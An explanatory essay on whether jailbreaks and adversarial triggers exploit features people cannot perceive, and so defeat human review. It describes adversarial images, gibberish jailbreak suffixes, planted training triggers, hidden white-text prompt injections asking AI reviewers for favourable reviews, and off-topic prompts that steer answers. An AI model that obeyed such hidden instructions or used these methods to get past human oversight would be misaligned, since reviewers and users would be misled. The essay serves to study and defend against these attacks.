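# Do jailbreaks exploit features humans cannot perceive, and does that defeat human oversight?

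## Jailbreaks, triggers, human review and the argument that connects them

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for building a weapon. Many jailbreaks use ordinary language, such as asking the model to play a role or making a request in a language that the training barely covered. Others are strings of characters that look like gibberish to a person, and similar attacks on image and audio systems use changes too faint to notice. These unreadable attacks have prompted the argument that if models respond to patterns people cannot perceive, a person who checks a model's inputs, outputs or training data may be unable to spot an attack. The argument combines findings about image recognition, some more than a decade old, with newer work on language models.

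### Safety training and refusal

A language model handles text as tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. A user or a program supplies some text, called a prompt, and the model computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, appends it and repeats. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, including plenty of dangerous material, and developers then train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the main method for this further training is to have people rate the model's outputs and then adjust the model towards the kind they rate highly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adds a written "constitution" of principles and has human trainers review responses during training.

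The resulting refusals are a learned tendency. Developers often put filters around the model, but no separate rule inside it blocks a forbidden answer, so a different input can make the same model comply. Doing this on purpose is called jailbreaking. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, traces the term to 2007, when owners of the first iPhone began to bypass Apple's restrictions on what they could install.

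Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a set of official definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe a jailbreak as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". That wording turns on the attacker's intention. Experiments need a definition by effect, and the usual measure is the attack success rate: the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, write it as follows for a suffix *s*, a string of tokens added to the end of a prompt:

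ASR(*s*) = (number of prompts on which *s* produces a jailbroken answer) / (number of prompts tested with *s*)

A suffix that works on 30 of 100 harmful prompts has a success rate of 30%. In that study, another language model classified which answers counted as jailbroken, a common method that adds some error.

Bengio and colleagues cite one project that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks against leading models. Developers train their models on known attacks, and attackers look for new ones.

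### Adversarial examples

Much of the vocabulary for these attacks comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "panda" to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model errs, though people would still judge it the same way. Vassilev and colleagues trace such attacks to work from 1988 and to 2004 studies of spam filters. The name dates from December 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, showed that the deep neural networks then transforming image recognition had the same weakness.

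Their method was a search. Take an image *x* that a classifier *f* labels correctly, choose a wrong label *l*, and look for the smallest change *r* that produces it:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here *x* is a list of *m* pixel values between 0 and 1, ‖*r*‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. In general, nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so the researchers approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine.

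Small adversarial changes caused misclassification in every sample tested. AlexNet labelled a whole set of photographs "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The size of the changes does not explain the effect. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time under random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, while far smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to 0%.

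Szegedy and colleagues also found that networks trained on different images shared much of the same weakness. They split 60,000 training digits into two halves, trained networks on each half, and tested each network on adversarial images made for networks trained on the other half. These images caused error rates of 5 to 8%, compared with 2 to 3% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers scaled the changes up from 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of that size still caused errors less than 3% of the time.

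The paper draws two conclusions that are in tension. One is that the changes are "not a random artifact of learning". The other is a guess that adversarial images lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability, which ordinary data almost never hits but which are packed densely around every normal image, much as rational numbers are among the reals. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took such results to suggest that even classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. Researchers are still studying why the weakness exists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same puzzle, in which two pictures look identical to the eye but get different labels.

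An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, but has to add, remove or swap whole tokens to change a sentence. A reader can therefore usually see the change to the text, even when it makes no sense to them.

### Universal attacks, transfer and triggers

An attack is universal when one fixed addition works on many different inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a universal attack on image classifiers, in which a single faint pattern makes a classifier err on most of the pictures an attacker adds it to. Similar attacks on language models use short strings that an attacker can put before or after almost any request.

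Transfer means that an attack found on one model or prompt also works on another. Ball and colleagues distinguish transfer across prompts from transfer across models, since a suffix can work on new prompts for the same model without working on a new model. They also observed that a suffix sometimes fails on the very prompt used to find it but succeeds on others. Because attacks can transfer, an attacker who cannot inspect a commercial model can search for an attack on a freely downloadable model and then try it on the commercial one.

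Vulnerability to universal attacks now varies widely between models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison from August, reports many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, using both random and expert-guided search. Finding none doesn't prove that none exist. For Grok and Gemini, expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many as random search.

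A trigger is an input pattern that reliably sets off a particular behaviour. Someone may discover one by running an automated search for patterns to which a finished model happens to respond. An attacker who controls part of the training data can also plant one by inserting examples that teach the model to link a pattern to a behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a small square of white pixels that makes a classifier output whatever label the attacker chose. In a language model, the planted pattern can be a word or phrase that acts as a universal jailbreak. It has to be rare in normal use, or people would stumble on it and become suspicious, but it does not have to look strange.

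### What human review consists of

Human review means a person inspecting a model's inputs, outputs or training data to stop or correct bad behaviour, and inspecting each of the three is a different job.

Software usually screens prompts before people read any of them. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, a documentation page for its AI services, authorised employees may look at flagged prompts and answers when the automated verdict is too uncertain, and they confirm or correct it. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* describes a similar process, in which staff may review material flagged by classifiers, blocklists and user reports. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, mental health and behavioural experts help interpret hard cases, since a user planning violence may never state the target, the means or the timing. Anthropic (2026) reports banning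 11.4 million accounts between January and June, and people can't have read more than a small fraction of the traffic behind that many bans.

Reviewers read a model's answers before its release as well as after. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes tests in which AI models grade Claude's responses and people check the grades. Rating answers for safety training is also a form of review, and an influential one, because the ratings shape the model's later behavior.

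Vetting training data is the hardest of the three to do by eye. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would ideally train on 11 trillion tokens. One person reading day and night would need tens of thousands of years to read that many. Developers therefore filter the data with software, and people look at samples, suspicious sources, or the much smaller datasets used late in training.

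Human review has well-known limits unrelated to strange inputs. Bengio and colleagues point out that decisions in a chat service with millions of users come too fast for a person to approve each one, and that people tend to trust automated systems too much. More staff, sampling and better procedures can ease these problems. But if the argument about imperceptible features is right, even a patient reviewer with unlimited time would fail.

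### The argument

It has three premises.

1. Effective universal jailbreaks and triggers work through features the model has learned, not through accidents.
2. People cannot perceive those features.
3. Human review works only if the reviewer perceives the feature that drives the behaviour.

Therefore human review fails against effective universal jailbreaks and triggers.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject or narrow a premise. If premise 2 is true of only some attacks, the conclusion holds only for those.

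A feature is a measurable property of an input that a model uses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, formally define it as any function from inputs to numbers, such as how "furry" an image is. Under that definition, premise 1 risks being trivially true, since one can describe whatever an attack changes as some function of the input. The word "learned" narrows the premise by requiring that the feature carry information about the right answer in ordinary data and that the model be sensitive to it for that reason.

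Read this way, the premise has considerable support. Training pushes a classifier to use any signal that predicts the label, and gives it no reason to prefer a tail or a pair of ears to an equally predictive pattern that means nothing to us. Many attacks also transfer between models, which would be surprising if they exploited accidents, since those should differ from one model to the next. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to separately trained models picking up similar features, including "non-robust" ones, which predict well but which a small change can reverse. The low-probability pockets described in the 2013 paper suggest a less orderly cause, as does a theoretical argument, reported in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, that jailbreaks are inevitable because errors are built into a model's mathematical structure. Ilyas and colleagues also concede that adversarial examples can have other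 causes, and cite some that another researcher built without using non-robust features.

Premise 1 would gain support if a new model trained only on the suspected feature did well on normal data, or if tracing an attack through a model's internal activations showed that it acts on mechanisms the model also uses on ordinary inputs. Attacks that work on one model but fail on another trained the same way from a different random start would count against the premise.

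Premise 2 is appealing because the altered panda still looks like a panda and Ball and colleagues call the suffixes they study "nonsensical", but people who fail to notice a feature unprompted may still be able to perceive it. To test this, researchers could show people altered images or machine-generated prompts, ask them what the model will do, and compare their scores with what guessing would give (50% if there are two options). Scores that stay at chance would favour the premise. Scores reliably above chance would count against it, as would universal attacks that anyone can read. The techniques that Bengio and colleagues list include priming a model with examples of compliance and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, both of which a person can follow. How much of the premise holds therefore depends partly on which attacks work on the models people use.

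Premise 3 seems close to common sense, since reviewers act on what they notice and a picture that looks untouched gives them no reason to act. Ilyas and colleagues reach a related conclusion about explanations, which is that while a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its decisions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An experiment could test whether the point carries over to review by giving reviewers a mixture of clean and attacked material and counting catches and false alarms separately for prompts, answers and training data. The premise looks right if reviewers catch nothing until someone points out the feature, and wrong if they catch attacks by other signs. For example, a reader may stop a prompt because it ends in gibberish, without knowing why the gibberish works, or may recognise a harmful answer without ever seeing the prompt.

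When a planted trigger is an ordinary phrase, a reviewer can read it and have no reason to suspect it, so perceiving the feature may be necessary for review but not enough. The conclusion also follows only if "perceive" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Someone who sees every character of a jailbreak suffix has perceived it in one sense, but may not know which property of it affects the model's output.

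## Four ways a person can fail to perceive a feature

In premises 2 and 3, failing to "perceive" a feature could mean at least four things. A change to an input may be undetectable, so that people cannot tell the altered version from the original. The model may receive text that the screen does not display. Text may be visible but unintelligible to the reader. Or text may be readable but have an effect on the model that nobody would predict.

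In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) drew distinctions similar to the four senses of "perceive", but based them on what an attacker has to get past a person rather than on what the person is unable to do. They objected that research on defences mostly assumed tiny changes to a given image, although few real attackers face that limit. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match has to keep the fight watchable but can crop the picture as crudely as they like. Other attackers only need an input that looks genuine to whoever sees it.

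### Undetectable changes

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) changed each pixel in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range. Depending on the change, a standard classifier labelled the photograph a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. This limit applies to each pixel separately, whereas Szegedy and colleagues measured the overall length of such a change.

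The limit restricts only the size of the change, and only an experiment can establish whether people see a change of that size. The natural test is to show people the original and altered images in random order and ask which one was altered. If they score 50% over many trials, the change is undetectable. Gilmer and colleagues remarked that by 2018 the changes studied were usually large enough to see, so the label "imperceptible" was usually inaccurate.

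A side-by-side comparison is harder for an attacker to pass than an ordinary review, because a reviewer rarely has the original and may miss a change that would be obvious next to it. Gilmer and colleagues prefer the word "indistinguishable" because it makes the comparison explicit.

Wichmann and Geirhos also conjecture that no change this small could make a person see a crocodile in the bananas. Their conjecture is about whether such changes fool people, not whether people notice them.

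Look-alike characters are a close equivalent in text. A Cyrillic "a" and a Latin "a" look the same on most screens, but a computer treats them as different characters. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, suggests using them defensively. A journal could plant an instruction that makes a chatbot swap such letters into any review it writes. The journal could then find every swapped letter with a simple search, even though a reader would see nothing unusual.

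### Text the screen does not display

In July 2025 Lin found 18 manuscripts on a public preprint server that contained instructions to AI reviewers, written in white or microscopic type. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three an instruction to recommend acceptance, two both, and three a detailed outline of which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. The count is a minimum, since authors could include such text in the version they submit for review and remove it from the public one. Placing instructions inside material that a model will process is called prompt injection. These instructions are not jailbreaks in the strict sense, because models don't learn to refuse to write kind reviews, but an attacker could hide a jailbreak in the same way.

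This kind of failure can be tested without a human subject. Lin describes an "OCR Consistency Test", which extracts the text stored in a file, runs character recognition on an image of the rendered page, and compares the two. Any text that appears only in the stored version is not displayed on the page.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, ran a small experiment that isolates the effect of hiding text. They made three versions of PDF files containing sums such as 1 + 2. One version had a black sentence at the top telling the model to skip the question and give a particular answer, another had the same sentence in white, and the third left it out. GPT-4o gave the dictated answer every time, whether the sentence was black or white. DeepSeek-V3 often obeyed the black sentence, but the white one had no apparent effect on it. Three reasoning models, which work through a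 problem before answering, never gave a wrong answer dictated by the white text, though some still obeyed the black text. The test used models from 2024 and 2025 and only four sets of questions, so the results are weak evidence of how often hidden text works today.

In a side check in the same study, the researchers gave the models screenshots of two of the files instead of the files themselves, and none of the models could see the white text. A model looking at the page therefore missed the sentence, just as a person would. The models' advantage in the main experiment came from receiving the file, while a person sees the page. DeepSeek-V3 may have ignored white text but not black because the service dropped the hidden sentence when converting the file, but the study does not settle this.

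### Unintelligible text

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) introduced the kind of search behind many later gibberish attacks. It looked for short strings that push a model towards one chosen output across many different inputs. The search required access to a model's internals, but the strings also worked on other models. One string made a question-answering model give the same violent phrase in reply to many different "why" questions. Later searches applied the idea to safety-trained chat models, and typically produce a suffix that mixes word fragments, punctuation and stray symbols.

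Testing for this sense requires asking a reader both what the string says and whether anything about the prompt looks out of place. Most people would be unable to say what a gibberish suffix means but would immediately notice that it looks out of place. The test also has to specify the reader, because people differ in what they can understand. A request in Welsh is unintelligible to most reviewers but not to a Welsh speaker, and someone who has studied machine-generated prompts may find more in them than a newcomer does.

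Attacks on speech recognition show how this differs from being undetectable. Gilmer and colleagues describe hidden voice commands that people hear as meaningless noise but a device interprets as instructions. Follow-up work fooled speech-to-text systems with audio that was 99% similar to a clean recording. A listener would notice the noise in the first attack, but might well not notice the changes to the recording in the second.

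### Readable text with an unpredictable effect

The best-known example is a remark about cats from *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which looked for irrelevant sentences that make models fail at mathematics. The researchers took 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 could solve and had another model rewrite each one up to 20 times until V3 got it wrong, which worked for 574 of them. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, also got about a fifth of those wrong. The researchers then picked out three sentences from the successful rewrites that anyone could append to any problem: a piece of advice about saving money, a question suggesting a wrong number, and the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives.

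The cat sentence left R1's error rate unchanged (1.0 times the baseline) and raised that of a smaller model trained on R1's answers to 1.24 times the baseline. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The misleading number doubled R1's errors, but a reader could easily guess that a wrong hint might mislead. The paper also reports that R1's error rate tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%, but that figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer.

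To test for this sense, researchers would check whether people can predict the model's behaviour better than chance. In some cases, predicting the effect may be impossible for reasons unrelated to human perception. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words in front of benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. But on the worst-affected tenth of questions, after a correction for random variation, accuracy fell by up to 12 points for GPT-5.5 and up to 53 for Mistral Large 3. Gains on other questions hid these losses in the average.

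The questions that changed differed from model to model. On two of the benchmarks, the average correlation between models was 0.00, so knowing which questions affected one model did not help predict which would affect another. Ambiguous wording did not predict the changes either. A model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but barely predicted the direction. If a reviewer cannot foresee effects like these, anyone else who had only the text would fail too.

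### Off-topic prompts that change a model's answers

The most ambitious study of readable but irrelevant text is *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers searched for system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question) that appear unrelated to the task but still change how the model performs.

The search starts with one model, Qwen3.5-27B, writing 24 candidate prompts. Its instructions forbid it to name or evoke the subject of the questions, and tell it to avoid generic coaching such as "be precise" or "find the correct answer". A word filter then removes any candidate with a forbidden term. For mathematics, these terms include "number", "equation", "calculate" and "proof". The target model answers a batch of questions with each remaining prompt, and the prompt's score is the share it gets right. The search uses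 only the target model's answers, not its internals. Qwen rewrites the best five prompts into 24 new ones, and this repeats for three rounds, mostly on fresh questions. The winner is chosen on a separate set of questions and measured on another.

The results are odd to read. The winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B on school mathematics describes the model as an archivist who feeds each inquiry to a fire until one symbol is left.

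The researchers tested four models, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks covering school and competition mathematics, medical exams, graduate-level and elementary science, murder mysteries and a broad mix of academic subjects. They compared the prompts with PromptWizard, a tool that tunes a prompt openly for each benchmark, and with several general-purpose prompts. The best known is zero-shot chain of thought, an instruction to reason step by step, given without worked examples.

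| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks (%) | Off-topic prompt | PromptWizard | Zero-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7 | 39.6 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7 | 34.1 | 35.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.8 | 58.1 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 59.8 |

Much of the lead on the largest model may come from a cap on answer length. The researchers limited answers to 256 tokens, fewer than 200 English words. A model that reasons at length can reach the cap before it states an answer, and many of the winning prompts tell the model to be brief. The researchers also searched for a single prompt per model to use on all seven benchmarks. The one for Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.3%, as good as the seven specialised prompts. It tells the model to leave out introductions and explanations and give only the result. A reader could easily predict that this shortens the answers, and someone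 who knew about the cap might even predict the better score.

Batorski and colleagues then changed the goal of the search from raising accuracy to steering the model towards particular answers. They succeeded most clearly in making models choose option A. On the elementary science questions, Llama-3.2-1B picked A 35% of the time when directly told to pick the first answer and 82% of the time with an off-topic prompt. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate rose from 90% to almost 100%.

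The prompts worked less well for other goals. On the graduate science questions, the prompts designed to produce wrong answers made Qwen3.5-27B answer wrong 72% of the time, but guessing among the four options would be wrong 75% of the time. For numerical goals, direct orders worked much better on that model than the off-topic prompts: 90% against 69% for even numbers, 66% against 15% for primes and 78% against 18% for numbers below ten. The smaller models gave primes 13 to 17% of the time under either kind of prompt, so Qwen3.5-27B's 15% probably reflects how often the answers are prime anyway.

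The steering prompts are also more relevant than they seem. The sample prompt for option A describes a sentinel in a cave who records only the first breath. The one for even numbers asks for an ending like a matched pair, and the one for primes asks for a result that nobody can split into smaller pieces. These are riddles with fairly easy solutions. To show that the prompts were unrelated to the task, the researchers used numerical representations of meaning to compare them with descriptions of each benchmark, and found them about as distant as random text. But that measures whether a prompt resembles the questions, and a prompt that has nothing to do with chemistry can still hint at "pick the first one". The researchers did not test human readers. Given four options and the cave prompt, people might well guess A far more often than chance.

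An experiment with gibberish supports the same conclusion. The researchers generated prompts made mostly of symbols and invented syllables, with a few English words requesting an answer. On graduate science questions, these raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy to 55%, as much as readable prompts did. But when the goal was to make the model choose option A, the gibberish prompts succeeded only 57% of the time, compared with almost 100% for readable ones. Much of the steering toward option A evidently depended on meaning that a person could also read.

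The prompts transferred poorly. Prompts found for OLMo-3-7B on school mathematics gave that model 90% accuracy. They gave Qwen3.5-0.8B only 38%, compared with 53% from prompts found for Qwen itself. Prompts found on one mathematics benchmark worked fairly well on the other. Prompts found on medical questions cut OLMo's school mathematics score to 14%, perhaps because prompts tuned on multiple-choice questions lead the model to answer with a letter when the right answer is a number. The researchers left open whether off-topic prompts can work as jailbreaks.

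### Where the senses come apart

| Example | Does the person see it? | Can they say what it means? | Could they guess the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny pixel change | Probably not | There is nothing to read | No |
| White text in a document | Not on the page | Yes, once someone displays it | Yes, once someone displays it |
| Gibberish suffix | Yes, at once | No | Not from its meaning, though it looks like an attack |
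| Remark about cats | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Reviewers can easily see a gibberish suffix, but hardly any can interpret it. Hidden text, such as white type on a white page, is easy to understand once it is made visible. The two problems need different remedies. Showing reviewers the extracted text reveals the white type, but it doesn't help them interpret a suffix they could already see.

The categories can overlap. The made-up words that Zhang and colleagues used are unintelligible and have unpredictable effects, and an attacker could hide a gibberish suffix in white type.

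### Which sense each premise needs

Premise 1, that effective attacks work through features the model has learned, does not depend on what "perceive" means. Premises 2 and 3 do, and people tend to defend them using different senses of the word. Someone can defend premise 2 by pointing out that nobody can read a gibberish suffix, and premise 3 by pointing out that reviewers cannot object to a change they cannot see. Both points are reasonable, but no conclusion follows from combining them, because the first is about reading and the second is about noticing.

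If "perceive" means "detect", the argument holds for a reviewer who looks only at the input. It then applies to faint changes to images and sound, and to oddities such as look-alike letters, but not to the visible suffixes that make up much of the evidence about language models.

Hidden text satisfies premises 2 and 3 only while the reviewer sees just the rendered page. The feature that drives the model's behaviour is the meaning of an ordinary sentence, which people understand at least as well as models do. The conclusion is therefore true only of reviewers whose software doesn't show the hidden text.

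If "perceive" means "understand", premise 2 is plausible for many suffixes, but premise 3 is wrong because people can refuse prompts they do not understand. Doing so causes false alarms, since honest prompts also contain code, identifiers and unfamiliar languages.

The version about unpredictable effects is the most worrying one for text. A reviewer has no reason to stop a harmless-looking sentence, so premise 3 is at its strongest, at least for someone who reads prompts and never sees the answers. But this version lacks evidence for the other two premises. Premise 2 would need experiments in which people guess the effects of such sentences no better than chance, and neither the cat study nor *Spurious Prompts* included any. Premise 1 concerns universal attacks, but the cat sentence had little effect by itself, and the off-topic prompts worked mainly on the model that the search had targeted.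 Many of those prompts would not pass as harmless either. A reviewer who found a page about sealed chambers and silent bells before a mathematics question might not know its purpose but would probably question it.

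## Non-robust features and the dispute over whether they are real

Most of the evidence for premise 1, that effective attacks work through features a model has learned, comes from image classifiers, especially experiments that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. Until then, researchers mostly treated adversarial examples as malfunctions caused by overfitting (learning the quirks of particular training examples) or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many adversarial examples exploit signals that do predict the right answer. Other researchers have since reproduced their main result, but they disagree about what it means, and some attacks don't fit the explanation at all.

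### The definitions

Suppose a classifier has to tell two classes apart, and the correct label *y* is either +1 or −1. A feature *f* turns an input *x* into a number. Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, so that multiplying a feature by ten doesn't make it look better.

A feature is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0

E is the average over inputs and labels drawn from the data. The product *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive when the feature agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees, so *ρ* measures how strongly the feature correlates with the label. With this scaling, *ρ* can't exceed 1.

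A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst change an attacker may make:

E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0

Here *δ* is the change, and the minimum is taken over the permitted changes Δ(*x*), such as all those below a certain length. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with a *ρ* clearly above zero but fails the second even at *γ* = 0, which means that on average the attacker can make it point to the wrong label.

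The classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. Ordinary training sets the weights by the features' usefulness alone.

Human perception affects these formulas only through Δ, the set of permitted changes, which researchers choose because they expect people to overlook or disregard them. The formulas don't imply that people can't perceive a non-robust feature. The 2019 abstract calls such features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but a feature can be brittle and still be comprehensible. If every photograph had a faint but legible caption in one corner naming the animal, the caption would predict the label very well, but it would be non-robust because a small change could rewrite it.

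### A worked example

An input could consist of 10,000 separate numbers, each normally distributed with variance 1. The mean of each number is 0.03 when the label *y* is +1 and −0.03 when *y* is −1, so the label shifts each number only very slightly.

The sign of one number matches the label with probability Φ(0.03), or about 51%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of all 10,000 numbers also has a mean of 0.03 times the label, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label with probability Φ(3), or 99.9%.

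If an attacker shifts every number by 0.06 against the label, the average centres on −0.03 times the label and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack lowers the average's usefulness, after scaling, from 0.95 to −0.95. A single number with a mean of 2 times the label and the same variance is more robust, like a tail or a pair of ears in an image. Its sign is right 97.7% of the time, and the same shift lowers that only to 97.4%.

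A person who inspected the 10,000 numbers one at a time would not notice a shift of 0.06, because most of the numbers lie anywhere between −2 and 2. Even a perfect reasoner who knew the label and the size of the shift would be right only 51% of the time when judging from one number whether the attacker had altered the input. After averaging all 10,000, the same reasoner would be right 99.9% of the time. People can't combine the numbers this way by eye, but a pocket calculator could, provided someone knew which numbers to add and with which signs.

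Real photographs contain useful, non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, broke pictures of trucks and frogs down into component patterns, from coarse to fine. The finer patterns were less useful and less robust, and no single pattern was useful yet non-robust. Goh obtained a useful, non-robust feature by adding many non-robust patterns together, each with the sign that made it agree with the label.

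### The robustified training set

To find out how much real classifiers depend on such features, Ilyas and colleagues had to separate them from the robust ones. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so they used trained classifiers as filters. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

The first filter was a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which means it was trained on images altered to fool it, with their correct labels, until it learned to ignore features that a small change can reverse. The researchers then built a new training set.

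1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and record the activity it produces in the robust classifier's next-to-last layer, from which the classifier reads off its answer.
2. Pick another training picture at random, whatever it shows.
3. Alter the second picture over 1,000 small steps until it produces nearly the same activity as the dog.
4. Label the result "dog".

The starting picture is random, so anything the robust classifier ignores should have no systematic link to the new label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary classifier in place of the robust one. They then trained new classifiers on both sets without adversarial training.

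| How the classifier learned | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Under attack, change of length 0.25 (%) | Under attack, change of length 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

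The result in the third row was surprising because the classifier resisted many attacks, even though the training method was the same as in the first row and only the pictures had changed. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data.

That conclusion looks weaker now. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger set of attacks to test classifiers trained on robustified images. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range, and accuracy fell to about 12%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) allowed changes of 8/255. Its classifier trained on robustified images scored 2.0%, while an adversarially trained one scored 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues also used the weaker classifier as a filter, and the resulting images resembled the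 control set much more than the robustified set. Evidently, either fragile features had survived the first filtering or the new classifier had found new ones in the filtered images.

### The training sets that look mislabelled

The second experiment has held up better, and premise 1 depends on it more. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, chose a wrong label for each training picture, and altered the picture slightly until the classifier gave that label. On CIFAR-10 the change had a length of at most 0.5, which, spread evenly, would shift each pixel value by less than 1% of its range. They then trained a new classifier only on the altered pictures with their wrong labels, and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

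To a person, such a training set looks like normal photographs with the wrong labels. In one version, the researchers picked the wrong labels at random. In the other, they replaced each label with the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog".

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images (%) | Accuracy on clean restricted ImageNet images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
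| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, labels moved one place | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The classifier trained on the third set was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. A person who learned from the same set would call every dog a frog and score 0%. The classifier can only have learned "dog" from the faint changes that the researchers had added to pictures of another animal and that the first classifier took as signs of a dog. These changes must therefore contain something that also occurs in untouched pictures of dogs.

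The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than those from Restricted ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs sorted into nine groups of animals. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 categories in those groups, so a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if each category had the same number of test pictures. Training on either altered set would not produce a classifier that does this, but the imbalance makes the 64.4% score hard to compare with any simple baseline.

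Ilyas and colleagues then tested their idea that attacks transfer because models share fragile features. They trained five types of network on the set with moved labels. The types that learned most from this set were also the ones that the original attacks fooled most often, as expected if their explanation is right.

### Attacks that contain no useful feature

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper in August 2019, with replies from the same team. The most pointed comment was Nakkiran's (2019) *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran trained a target classifier and ten others like it from different random starting points, then searched for changes to the input that fooled the target but not the other ten.

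These attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as standard ones. Against a newly trained classifier, they succeeded only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with moved labels. A classifier trained on standard attacks got 23.7% of clean pictures right, and one trained on the new attacks got 2.5%. The second classifier had learned the wrong labels, much as a person would. Its training pictures fooled the target but contained nothing that helps to recognise a dog.

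A toy problem in the same comment shows how such weaknesses can arise. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves it and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised even the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

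In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They argued that fixing the bugs would not end the problem while useful non-robust features remained. They also noted that Nakkiran's attacks did not transfer and that a new classifier learned nothing from them, as their account of transfer predicts. Their reply is fair, though the original paper's title did suggest that adversarial examples are not bugs.

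Whether premise 1 holds depends largely on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who can't inspect the target needs an attack that transfers, and those attacks do seem to contain features. But an attacker with a copy of the model can use a bug instead, and for that attack the premise is false. There is also less to perceive in a bug. A person with perfect eyesight might notice that some pixels had changed, but they couldn't use knowledge of dogs and frogs to work out which label the change favours, because that depends on accidents of one network's training.

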